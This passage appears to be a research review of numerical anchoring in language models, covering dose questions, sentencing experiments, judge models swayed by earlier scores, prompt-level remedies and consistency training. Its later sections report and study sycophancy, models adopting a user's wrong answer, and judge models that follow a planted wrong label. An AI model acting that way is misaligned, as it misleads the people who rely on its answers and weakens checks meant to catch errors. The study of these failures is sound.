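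Random variation alone can be very large. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked models for doses for patients with kidney impairment. When they repeated identical prompts, the recommended daily doses varied by 50% to 469% on average. A tester who asks once with a high anchor and once with a low one could therefore easily see a twofold difference that the anchors didn't cause.

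Earlier doses matter in many real questions, and models often handle them badly. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 questions about adult doses of two common painkillers, paracetamol (acetaminophen) and ibuprofen. The correct answer was yes, no, or that the question lacked necessary information. For instance, one person asked whether to take another 500 mg of paracetamol because the first 500 mg hadn't worked well enough, but didn't say when they had taken the first dose.

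The models' accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%, while answering "no" every time would have scored 49.6%. They approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the rules prohibited. GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because it checked the daily limit of 4,000 mg but not the limit of 1,000 mg for a single dose. The most consistent model, GPT-5.6-terra, gave its most common answer in 93.6% of repeated tries but was right on only 54.8% of the questions.

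Adding the dosing rules to the prompt improved accuracy but could make the models overlook missing information. A dose test that always states the rule may therefore miss a different failure, so the version that omits the weight is worth running both with and without the rule.

Real medical records contain many numbers, and a model may pick the wrong one, which isn't necessarily anchoring. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for medical calculations, found that models frequently took values from the wrong visit. One patient's creatinine level, a blood measure of kidney function, was 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit and 2.0 mg/dL at an emergency admission six days later. A common formula for kidney function divides by creatinine, so using the first value instead of the second would double the result.

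The format of the record matters too. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on the same vital signs presented as structured data, in fixed sentences and in the style of real clinical notes. Most models found a requested value more than 85% of the time, but some scored below 15% on questions that required comparing or counting values. Performance dropped with the realistic notes, so a model that ignores a bed number in a clean two-line prompt might still go wrong in a long record. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) also found that extraneous information reduced performance on medical questions, and that further training on medical text did not fix the problem.

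Diagnostic anchoring is a different problem. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* describes it as early information, such as a triage label or a preliminary test result, having too much influence on later reasoning. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports this in language models that assess emergency patients. But a patient's main complaint is real evidence about the illness and usually isn't a number, so the finding can't show whether an irrelevant number would change a dose.

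### Dice and prison sentences

The best-known test of whether irrelevant numbers affect sentencing used loaded dice. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) gave legal professionals a fictitious case about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the procedure. The participants were junior lawyers with some experience of criminal cases. They rolled the dice to determine the prosecutor's demand, which was always either 3 or 9 months, and wrote it on their questionnaires. They then considered whether the demand was too low, too high or about right, and decided on a sentence as if they were the judge.

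The average sentence was 5.28 months after a 3 and 7.81 months after a 9. Dividing the 2.53-month difference by the difference of 6 between the anchors gives an anchoring index of about 0.42, close to the 0.36 for the wheel of fortune.

The correct index is 0, because the participants had rolled the number themselves and had no reason to think it was a hint. 79% said the demand was not relevant to their decision. At least some of them must have moved toward it anyway, because the other 21% would have had to shift by an average of about 12 months to produce the result alone, and all the sentences were between 1 and 12 months.

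More experience didn't prevent the effect. In a companion experiment, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience also gave longer sentences after a demand of 9 months, although the instructions said the demand was random. *Anchoring effect* describes an earlier study in which a computer science student played the prosecutor and made the demand in a rape case. Experienced judges gave sentences almost 8 months longer after a demand of 34 months than after one of 12 months, an index of about 0.36.

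Nobody can say what the correct sentence was in any of these cases. According to Englich, experienced judges who read the same shoplifting file chose anything from acquittal to 15 months. The experiments avoid this problem by assigning the anchors at random. Since both groups read the same file, a reliable difference between their averages must come from the anchor.

### The dice experiment with Jev

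*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) adapts the dice experiment for Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI. Jev takes a description of a situation and a set of possible answers. It returns a probability for each answer rather than text, and other software can use these probabilities directly.

Before the description of a shoplifting case, the prompt included a statement that someone had rolled two dice, along with their sum, from 2 to 12. Jev rated the appropriate sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months, and the researchers averaged the options, weighting each by the probability Jev gave it. They collected 500 responses for each of the 11 sums.

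| | After a 3 | After a 9 | Difference | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | 5.28 months | 7.81 months | 2.53 months | 0.42 |
| Jev | 6.248 months | 6.550 months | 0.302 months | 0.05 |

The irrelevant number clearly affected Jev's answers, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.287 to 0.318 months. But the effect is only about nine days, an eighth of the effect in people.

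The pattern across the other sums doesn't look entirely like anchoring. The average sentence generally rose from a sum of 5 upwards, but it fell as the sum rose from 2 to 4. It was 6.338 months after a 2, longer than after a 3, whereas a pull toward the number would have made it shorter. Jev may be reacting to particular numbers in ways that have little to do with their size.

The comparison with people is also loose. The lawyers rolled the dice themselves, treated the result as a prosecutor's demand and compared it with their own view. Jev only saw an incidental anchor, which usually has a weaker effect. A closer replication would present the dice sum as a randomly chosen demand and ask Jev whether it was too high or too low.

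The scale probably reduced the difference as well. The lawyers could choose 1 month or 12, but Jev had to stay between 3 and 9. Its average confidence never exceeded 17.6% for any sum, so it spread its probability widely over the options. An even spread over this scale averages 6 months, so a wide spread tends to keep the average near the middle. TypeSafe also warns that these scores have limited accuracy for finding exact values between the options.

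An index of 0.05 is within the 0.10 bound for invariance, but 500 repeats of a single case don't show how Jev would respond to a burglary or a fraud. Without a baseline, the experiment also can't show whether the high sums lengthened the sentence or the low ones shortened it.

### Grades after an earlier score

Companies often use language models as judges that grade the work of other models. If a text scores too low, another model revises it and the judge grades it again. The earlier score may still be in the prompt.

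*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tests whether such a score changes the next grade. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 or more counted as acceptable. The texts covered summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Each model graded each text 100 times at each of four temperatures and in each of three conditions, for a total of 192,000 attempted evaluations:

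| Condition | What the prompt added to the task, the text and the marking guide |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing |
| Revision | A note that the text was a revision |
| Earlier score | The revision note, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and an earlier score |

The researchers drew each earlier score at random from 0 to just below 4, so it carried no information about the text. The texts were the same in all three conditions.

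The table shows the full effect, which is the difference between the earlier-score condition and the baseline.

| Model | Shift in score | Standardised effect | Change in acceptance rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
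| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores, with standardised effects from 0.09 to 0.71. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose shift was too small to distinguish from zero. (The changes in acceptance for the last two models were also within the range of chance.)

The standardised effect poorly predicts how far a model's acceptance rate falls. The effect was largest for Llama-3.2-3B, but that model's acceptance rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points, while Claude-4.5-Sonnet's fell by 22.3 points. The size of the fall depends on how many scores are close enough to 4 for a small shift to push them below it.

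### Separating the score from the text around it

These shifts reflect more than the number, because the earlier-score prompt also differs from the baseline in describing the text as a revision and giving an attempt number. Subtracting the result of the revision condition removes the effect of the revision note, but not the effects of the attempt number or the different layout. A judge might also mark down any text that has already failed, whatever its score. The study lacks a matched control, such as the same layout with the score replaced by an irrelevant number or by the string of Xs that Owusu and colleagues used.

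Two smaller experiments with GPT-4.1 help show whether the value of the earlier score matters, because they varied it between 1.0 and 3.9. In the first, the model graded a piece of creative writing. Its average grade was 5.00 at baseline, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with an earlier score, so the note alone accounts for almost a third of the drop. With an earlier score in the prompt, the model's grade almost always began with a 4 instead of a 5, whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. The model seems to have reacted more to the presence of a failing score than to its value, although the digits after the decimal point could still have shifted with that value.

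In the second experiment, on a summary, GPT-4.1's grade clearly depended on the value of the earlier score, rising by about 0.27 points for each extra point, equivalent to an anchoring index of 0.27. The attempt number was the same every time, so it can't explain this slope. A steady pull of that strength toward the earlier scores would have lowered the average grade by about 0.47 points, close to the observed drop of 0.43. The value of the earlier score may therefore explain most of the effect on the summary and little of it on the other text, but two texts and one model are too few to say which pattern is typical.

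The prompt also presented the earlier scores as genuine, with no sign that they were random. A genuine score from a competent judge is evidence of quality, so some movement could be a legitimate update. It should be small, though, since the score supposedly belonged to an earlier version and the judge could read the current one. The company running the judge may want no movement at all, because a second opinion that partly repeats the first is less useful as a check.

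A separate classification test gives clearer evidence of harm because people had already determined the correct answers. GPT-4.1 classified messages from a compliance system as compliant, drifting from the approved campaign, or prohibited. The researchers compared its answers on 219 messages with no earlier label and with a wrong one. The wrong label reduced accuracy from 76.26% to 68.49%, a drop of 7.76 percentage points (95% interval 3.20 to 12.33).

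The published percentages also show which wrong answers the model gave. Correct answers fell from 167 to 150. Answers that matched the planted label rose from 25 to 41, while answers with the other wrong label only rose from 27 to 28. If the extra text had merely confused the model, both kinds of error should have increased. The content of the label therefore seems to have caused most of the drop in accuracy. But a label is a verbal cue, so this result doesn't show that a number would have the same effect.

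GPT-4.1 was also tested on another 222 messages that the system's original classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.62% of them at baseline and 22.97% with the revision note, but only 11.26% when it was shown the wrong label. A second check that includes the first verdict may therefore miss about half of the errors it would otherwise have caught.

### What a shift proves in each domain

| | Dose | Prison sentence | Grade |
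|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Known from the rule and the weight | Unknown within the legal range | Known only if people have checked the work |
| What a shift proves | The shifted answer is wrong | At least one of the two sentences is wrong | The grade depends on something other than the work |
| Most useful measure | Share of answers outside the tolerance | Anchoring index over many cases | Change in scores and in the pass rate |
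| Main rival explanation | The model used the wrong number in the calculation | The answer scale limited or distorted the shift | The words around the number caused the shift |

The dose test can support the firmest conclusion about a single answer, but it has the least direct evidence so far. The evidence on grades covers the most models, but all eight are now old, and most of it can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the text around it. For prison sentences, the result in humans is strong, but the result in language models comes from one case and one unusual model.

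With a dose, unlike a prison sentence or a grade, the tester also knows exactly how much a relevant number should change the answer. If the child's weight changes from 20 kg to 24 kg, the dose should rise from 300 mg to 360 mg. A model that still answers 300 mg has not adjusted for weight, the only number in the prompt that should have changed its answer.

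## Reducing the shift without retraining

People who find that a model's grades or prices depend on stray numbers usually can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt, the amount of reasoning or the text that reaches the model. A good remedy lowers the anchoring index for irrelevant numbers without weakening legitimate updates on relevant ones. Most studies of these remedies measured only whether the index fell.

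### Telling the model to ignore the number

Adding an instruction to the prompt takes almost no effort. Lou and Sun tried four instructions on the 12 forecasting questions that included a player's prediction. The table shows the median anchoring index, calculated from the differences they report.

| Added instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Reason step by step | 0.88 | 0.94 |
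| State general principles first | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Reflect on the answer and correct it | 0.94 | 0.86 |

None of these methods made much difference. A player's prediction is an informative anchor, so an index above 0 is not an error in most rows. But a user who asks the model to ignore the prediction wants an index of 0, and both models' indexes stayed above 0.9. This may be partly due to the wording of the prompt, which described the prediction as an expert's answer before asking the model to ignore it.

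Warning GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes worked better in some of the tests in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. On the one summary tested, the slope of the new grade against the earlier score fell from 0.27 to about −0.01, so the value of the earlier score no longer mattered. But the average grade was 0.46 points lower with an earlier score in the prompt than without one, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Something other than the value was still lowering the grade, perhaps the information that the text had already failed once.

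The warning also raised the grade from 4.25 to 4.50 when there was no earlier score to disregard. A tester who adds a warning only to the anchored prompts would mistake this side effect for a reduction in anchoring. Asking for a step-by-step analysis of each criterion was worse on both measures, with a slope of 0.51 and a drop of 0.63 points, and it used 18% more tokens.

A wrong label had cut GPT-4.1's accuracy on the compliance messages by almost 8 percentage points, and the warning removed this drop. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the model saw the label, about 2 points below its accuracy with neither label nor warning. The warning worked less well on messages the original classifier had got wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% of these when it saw no label and 22.5% when it saw the wrong one.

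A warning that names the tactic can also reduce the shift. In the negotiations that Takenami and colleagues ran, a high opening offer raised the price that GPT-4 buyers paid by 38% of the gap between the two target prices, and a warning cut this to 29%. For Llama 3 buyers, the increase fell from 44% to 31%. Even with the warning, the buyers paid more than when the seller had no instruction to open high.

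### Adding more hints

Lou and Sun had more success when they gave GPT-4 both players' predictions, one low and one high. On eight of the 12 questions, the average answer was within 1% of the answer without any prediction. In the Ottawa example, the predictions were 60°F and 76°F, and GPT-4 answered 68.5°F on average, compared with 68°F without them.

But a model that simply averaged the two predictions, 60 and 76, would also answer 68, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4 had become less suggestible. On the other four questions, the original answer didn't lie between the two predictions, and GPT-4 moved far from it. One answer rose from 16 to 22, and another almost doubled.

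Collecting several independent forecasts is still good practice, because their errors partly cancel. Adding a second irrelevant number to balance the first makes little sense, because choosing it requires already knowing roughly what the answer should be.

### Rethinking and altered decoding

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* tests several remedies on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B:

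- **Caution:** a line asking the model to interpret the question carefully and think cautiously.
- **Background fact:** a relevant fact that doesn't give away the answer.
- **Second attempt:** a request to rethink the first answer and give a more accurate one.
- **Two-phase prompt:** a request to set out independent criteria for the answer, as if there were no reference value, followed by a request for a new answer based on them. The model has up to 128 tokens for the criteria.
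- **Altered decoding:** a method called DoLa, which compares the model's predictions at an earlier layer with those at the final layer and favours words that gained probability in between. The researchers tried it with two choices of earlier layer.

The table shows the percentage of questions that still counted as anchored.

| Remedy | Llama, comparative | Llama, incidental | Qwen, comparative | Qwen, incidental |
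|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 29.0 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| Caution | 38.3 | 34.3 | 46.7 | 37.5 |
| Background fact | 43.3 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| Second attempt | 36.7 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 37.5 |
| DoLa, lower layer | 36.7 | 38.9 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| DoLa, higher layer | 38.3 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| Two-phase prompt | 19.0 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 50.0 |

The two-phase prompt did best overall. It cut the share of all questions that were anchored from 34.7% to 24.7% in Llama, but in Qwen it rose from 40.0% to 40.8%. The improvement came entirely from the comparative questions, where the anchors are useful hints. None of these remedies lowered the share for incidental numbers in either model, which are the numbers a model should clearly ignore.

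Some of the increases may not be due to anchoring. The incidental score also rises when answers become more variable, which extra turns of conversation could easily cause. The background facts may also have acted as anchors. For example, one question asked how many billion pieces of plastic packaging UK homes discard each year, and the added fact was that the UK has about 27.8 million households.

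DoLa also requires access to the model's layers, so someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use it.

### Longer reasoning

The two reasoning models in SynAnchors had the lowest overall shares of anchored questions, but the share for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, was only slightly higher. The models also differ in other ways, such as what they know, so the gap could have causes other than reasoning.

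DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where its estimates didn't shift toward the anchor. The researchers suggest that other information gradually dilutes the anchor's influence. Alternatively, the model may discuss the anchor only when it has already treated it as relevant.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested the effect of reasoning more directly. The study used 30 of the management scenarios by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases, and seven models from four families. Kraishan compared reasoning models with non-reasoning versions or close relatives, and requested different limits on the number of reasoning tokens. The models didn't all respect those limits, as their average use shows:

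| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3, thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 did not make it reason any longer. A tester who recorded only the requested limits would have concluded that eight times as much reasoning made no difference.

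Across the six biases, the reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts. Their average bias was 0.031 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074. Bias also did not reliably fall as the models used more tokens. On the anchoring questions, all seven models moved toward the anchor, by an average of 0.163 of the answer scale. The study had only five anchoring questions, so it could have missed a modest reduction in anchoring.

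The two studies may disagree because they asked different types of question. Reasoning about a factual question can bring up relevant facts that move the model's estimate away from the anchor, but a budget question with no correct answer gives the model fewer such facts to recall. The negotiation results don't fully fit either pattern, since reasoning helped QwQ resist a high opening offer but helped o1 only after a warning. Anyone relying on longer reasoning should therefore test it on their own questions, with reasoning on and off in the same model, and record how many tokens the model uses.

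Kraishan also tried a much simpler remedy, instructing the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring on all five questions, but only by 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the effect. Five of the seven models improved, while DeepSeek-V3 became more anchored. The result fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). A two-sided sign test cannot reach significance with only five questions, because even improvement on all five gives p = 0.0625. The test would be easy to repeat with 50 questions.

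### Asking for several estimates

A model that gives a range of possible answers might rely less on any one number. Jhang tested this by asking for five estimates in a single reply, each with a weight, and taking the weighted average. On a question about a birdwatcher, for example, GPT-6.1 Sol gave probabilities of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5% with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The average was 1.925%, almost the same as the model's direct answer of 2%.

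For random numbers, the average anchoring index fell from 0.946 to 0.338 in Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.039 to 0.197 in gpt-oss-120B. Jhang reports both changes only descriptively. The only formal test of whether the format changed this index used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found no significant difference.

Asking for five estimates instead of one also changed accuracy on other tasks. When Jhang told gpt-oss-120B what had happened and then asked how likely that outcome was, the model's error rose by 10.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5.5's error on the same task fell by 4.2 points. On problems with a known correct probability, Claude Sonnet 5.5 became about 1 point less accurate.

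A follow-up experiment tested the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them in the average. Asking for weights increased the error on probability problems by 2.75 points, whereas using a weighted average instead of a plain one changed it by only 0.05 points. The extra error therefore came from changing what the model had to write.

Jhang also tried unusual answer scales, which make it harder to copy a percentage from the prompt. In a pilot with GPT-4o-mini and only four problems per condition, replacing a scale of 0 to 100 with one of 0 to 13 reduced the gap between answers after high and low anchors from 3.27 to 0.87 percentage points. In a larger preregistered experiment, smaller scales sharply reduced the share of answers that matched a percentage in the prompt, but also made the answers less accurate.

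Averaging the answers from several separate calls reduces random variation but not the shift, because every call contains the same anchor.

### Removing the number before the model sees it

All the remedies so far leave the number in the prompt. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can disregard something it has read. They asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender in the prompt. Race and gender are verbal cues rather than numbers, but the problem is similar.

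The table shows how far the answers were, on average, from those the same model gave when it never saw the person's race or gender. The distances are in log-odds, so 0 would mean the answers matched exactly.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
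| Answer from a version without them, in the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved the model's answers further from those it gave without the information. Some instructions reduced the average advantage of one group over another, but they also changed decisions in ways unrelated to removing the information.

A model told to ignore a detail has to infer the estimate it would have produced without that detail. It can't observe that estimate, so it may correct too little, too much or in the wrong direction. Leaving the detail out of a new call removes the need for any correction. The call must be new because, as the last row of the table shows, the edited version didn't help while the original was still in the conversation.

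The same idea gives a two-call procedure for numbers:

1. The first call receives the full prompt and returns an edited copy, without answering the question. It leaves out every number that carries no information about the quantity, together with the words that refer to that number.
2. The second call starts a new conversation that contains only the edited copy. Software passes its answer straight to the user.

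Suppose the prompt about the bridge repair starts with "Ticket 88" and adds that the contractor finished 34 of its last 40 repairs on schedule. The first call should delete the ticket number and keep the contractor's record. The second call can't anchor on 88 because the number isn't in its prompt.

Software should make both calls, one to remove the number and one to estimate, every time rather than let the model decide. When Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 a tool for calling a fresh copy of itself and told it to ignore race and gender, it used the tool in only 24% of cases. Its edited prompts never named the person's race or gender, but a third of them still contained gendered pronouns. Similarly, if the first call deletes "240" but leaves "Did the library lend more than that?", the second call's prompt still hints at the missing number.

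Passing the second answer straight to the user also matters, because a model that sees it first may not follow it. In a test on disputes between the user and someone else, researchers showed each model a blind copy's answer. GPT-4.1 followed it 79% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 85%, and both followed it more often when it favoured the user.

The procedure roughly doubles the number of calls and the waiting time. More seriously, the first call may delete a useful number. Suppose a model has an index of 0.3 for irrelevant numbers and 0.6 for informative ones, and that 0.6 is correct. If the first call removes 90% of the irrelevant numbers and 25% of the informative ones, the indices fall to 0.03 and 0.45. Source selectivity rises from 0.30 to 0.42, and the model would probably pass an invariance test, even though it loses a quarter of the evidence it should use. Christian and Mazor's experiments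 don't show how often a model would make such mistakes with numbers.

Many irrelevant numbers can be found and removed without a model. A ticketing system can leave the ticket number out of the prompt, and a short program can strip page numbers from a document. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* also recommends leaving out earlier scores where the workflow allows it. Removing numbers this way costs less than any of the remedies above, so it is the best one to try first. The two-call procedure is for text that mixes relevant and irrelevant numbers.

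### Choosing and checking a remedy

| Remedy | Evidence | Side effect or limit | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore the number | Little effect on GPT-4 and GPT-4o forecasts; mixed results for GPT-4.1 as a judge | Can change answers even when there is nothing to ignore | Add the same instruction to the baseline |
| Hints from several angles | Worked on eight of 12 forecasts | The answer may just follow the average of the hints | Include pairs of hints on the same side of the baseline |
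| Two-phase prompt | Helped Llama overall but not Qwen | No improvement on incidental numbers | Score comparative and incidental anchors separately |
| Altered decoding | Little overall change in two small models | Requires access to the model's layers | Compare both decoding methods on the same questions |
| Longer reasoning | Low scores in SynAnchors; no benefit in Kraishan's test | More tokens and a longer wait | Switch reasoning on and off in one model, and log the tokens used |
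| Restating the numbers | Small improvement on all five questions, not significant | Made one model more anchored | Repeat with at least 50 questions |
| Five weighted estimates | Index fell in one model and rose in another, with no formal test of either change | Can reduce accuracy on other tasks | Measure error as well as the index |
| Removing the number | Prevents any effect of a number that is fully removed | May delete useful evidence | Count the irrelevant numbers left in and the informative ones taken out |

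## Training a model to ignore irrelevant numbers

The remedies described so far leave the model unchanged, so someone has to apply them to every prompt. A developer who can train the model may be able to make it less sensitive to irrelevant numbers. The main method is consistency training, which teaches a model to answer a prompt containing a cue as it would have answered without the cue. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions in which the cue is a user's opinion, and very little comes from numerical estimates.

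### One training example, step by step

Suppose a developer wants a model to ignore ticket numbers:

1. Write a clean prompt with no cue, such as the question about the town library.
2. Put it to the model and record the reply. Suppose the model answers 200.
3. Make a second version of the prompt with a cue, such as "Ticket 850" at the top.
4. Train the model to give the recorded reply, 200, to the second version.
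5. Repeat this with thousands of questions and many different cues.

The developer doesn't need to know how many books the library lends, because the training target is the model's own answer. Taking the target from another model can reduce accuracy. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on replies from the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. Gemini's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they trained Gemini on its own replies instead, it scored 89.1%.

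### What each method matches

The methods differ in what must stay the same when the cue is added. In the formulas below, x is the clean prompt and x′ is the same prompt with the cue.

The original method matches the output. It is called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), and it comes from Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. If y is the reply that the original model gave to x, then

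loss = −log P(y | x′)

Training lowers the loss by making the recorded reply more probable when the cue is present. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the loss from 2.3 to 0.9.

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, matches the model's internal states instead:

loss = average over layers and tokens of ‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

h₀ is the list of numbers that a layer of the original model passes to the next layer, and h is the same list in the model being trained. The average covers only the text at the end that both prompts share, so if the ticket number comes after the question, there is almost nothing to match. Before any training, Irpan and colleagues copied the clean states into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read prompts in which the user favoured a wrong answer. The model then avoided that answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without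 the copied states.

Attention consistency training (AttCT) comes from Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. As a model processes each token, it assigns weights to the earlier tokens that determine how much it draws on each one. The method matches these weights:

loss = average over layers, attention heads and tokens of JSD(A₀(x), A(x′))

A₀ denotes the weights in the original model, and A denotes those in the model being trained. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of weights are identical and largest when they don't overlap. The aim is to stop the cue from changing which parts of the question the model draws on.

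These three methods use a target that the developer computes from the original model. On-policy consistency training, from Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, has the model write its own replies to x′ during training. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only x, then scores each token of the reply:

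score = log P(token | x′, model in training) − log P(token | x, original model)

A positive score means the cue has made the token too likely, and training makes it less likely. For example, if the model gives "850" a probability of 0.5 with the ticket in its prompt, and the frozen copy gives it 0.05, the score is 2.3. This example treats each number as one token for simplicity. Training this way corrects mistakes the model makes, rather than only showing it good replies.

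Rate matching consistency training (RMCT) looks at just one feature of the reply, such as whether the final answer is the one the cue favours. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, sample many replies to both prompts and use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded replies more likely:

reward = −(p − p₀) × (T − p)

T is 1 if this reply gives the favoured answer and 0 if it doesn't. The share of replies that give the favoured answer is p with the cue and p₀ without it. If the shares are 40% and 5%, a reply that gives the favoured answer gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other reply gets −0.35 × −0.4 = +0.14. The rewards shrink to 0 as the two shares become equal.

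### Results on sycophancy

All five methods have reduced sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 prompts in which the user suggested an answer. On new kinds of question, a wrong suggestion raised the share of answers matching it by 23 percentage points before training and by 3 points after. In a control model trained on its own replies to clean prompts, the increase was 16 points, so most of the improvement came from the pairing rather than from extra training alone.

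The training also reduced the average effect of eight kinds of cue that the model hadn't seen in training, from 43 to 27 points (compared with 38 in the control), but the results varied widely by cue. The effect of an irrelevant fact about one of the options, such as the position of its first letter in the alphabet, fell from 14 to 6 points. The model still changed its verdict almost as often when two options swapped places (49% of the time, down from 51%).

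Irpan and colleagues compared output matching with activation matching on five newer models. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user preferred.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

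The two methods did about equally well on the Gemma models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve, and activation matching made no clear difference to it.

Gautam and colleagues found that attention matching left about 2% of the original effect of suggested answers on one held-out test, averaged over five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Activation matching did best on a second test, leaving 3%. The ranking of methods also depends on the behavior being trained away. When the researchers trained a Gemma model not to give distressed replies after repeated rejection, output matching almost eliminated those replies, but every method that matches internal states made them more common.

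On-policy training worked better than fine-tuning on recorded replies when Han and colleagues compared the two on Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-30B and gpt-oss-20B. On average, the models adopted a user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after fine-tuning on recorded replies and 8.1% after on-policy training. Fine-tuning on recorded replies also cut gpt-oss-20B's scores on three general tests by 15 to 35 percentage points, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of their original values.

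Rate matching did at least as well as output matching on cues that were not in training. Imran and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20B on one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on five others. Both methods reduced the average effect of those five cues by a similar amount in Llama, but only rate matching reduced it in gpt-oss-20B. Rate matching used 64 training questions and output matching used 2,048, but rate matching took much more computing power because it sampled 128 replies to each version of each question, or 16,384 in total.

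These results may not carry over to numerical estimates. A multiple-choice cue points to one of a few options, so it changes the model's answer only if the model switches options. An anchor can move an estimate from 200 to 212 without the model giving the anchor as its answer. The cues also differ because a user's opinion is a claim about the answer, while a ticket number is unrelated to it.

### The direct evidence on numbers

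*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* reports the only direct test found so far of fine-tuning against numerical anchors. In this small test, the researchers fine-tuned two models on part of SynAnchors, then counted how many questions still showed anchoring.

| Questions that counted as anchored | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
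|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | 38.3% | 38.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| Incidental | 29.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| All | 34.7% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 37.0% |

The whole improvement came from incidental numbers and involved very few questions. Qwen's percentages correspond to a fall from 40 anchored questions to 37. Llama's are consistent with a fall from 34 of 98 questions to 32 of 96, and the two missing questions may have been dropped because the model gave too few usable answers. But Qwen's average relative error on incidental questions rose from 0.233 to 0.252.

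The test also understates the effect of fine-tuning on new questions, because the totals include the original results for questions used in training. Only the remaining questions were tested again. If half the questions were used in training, the actual change on the other half would be about twice as large as the reported change.

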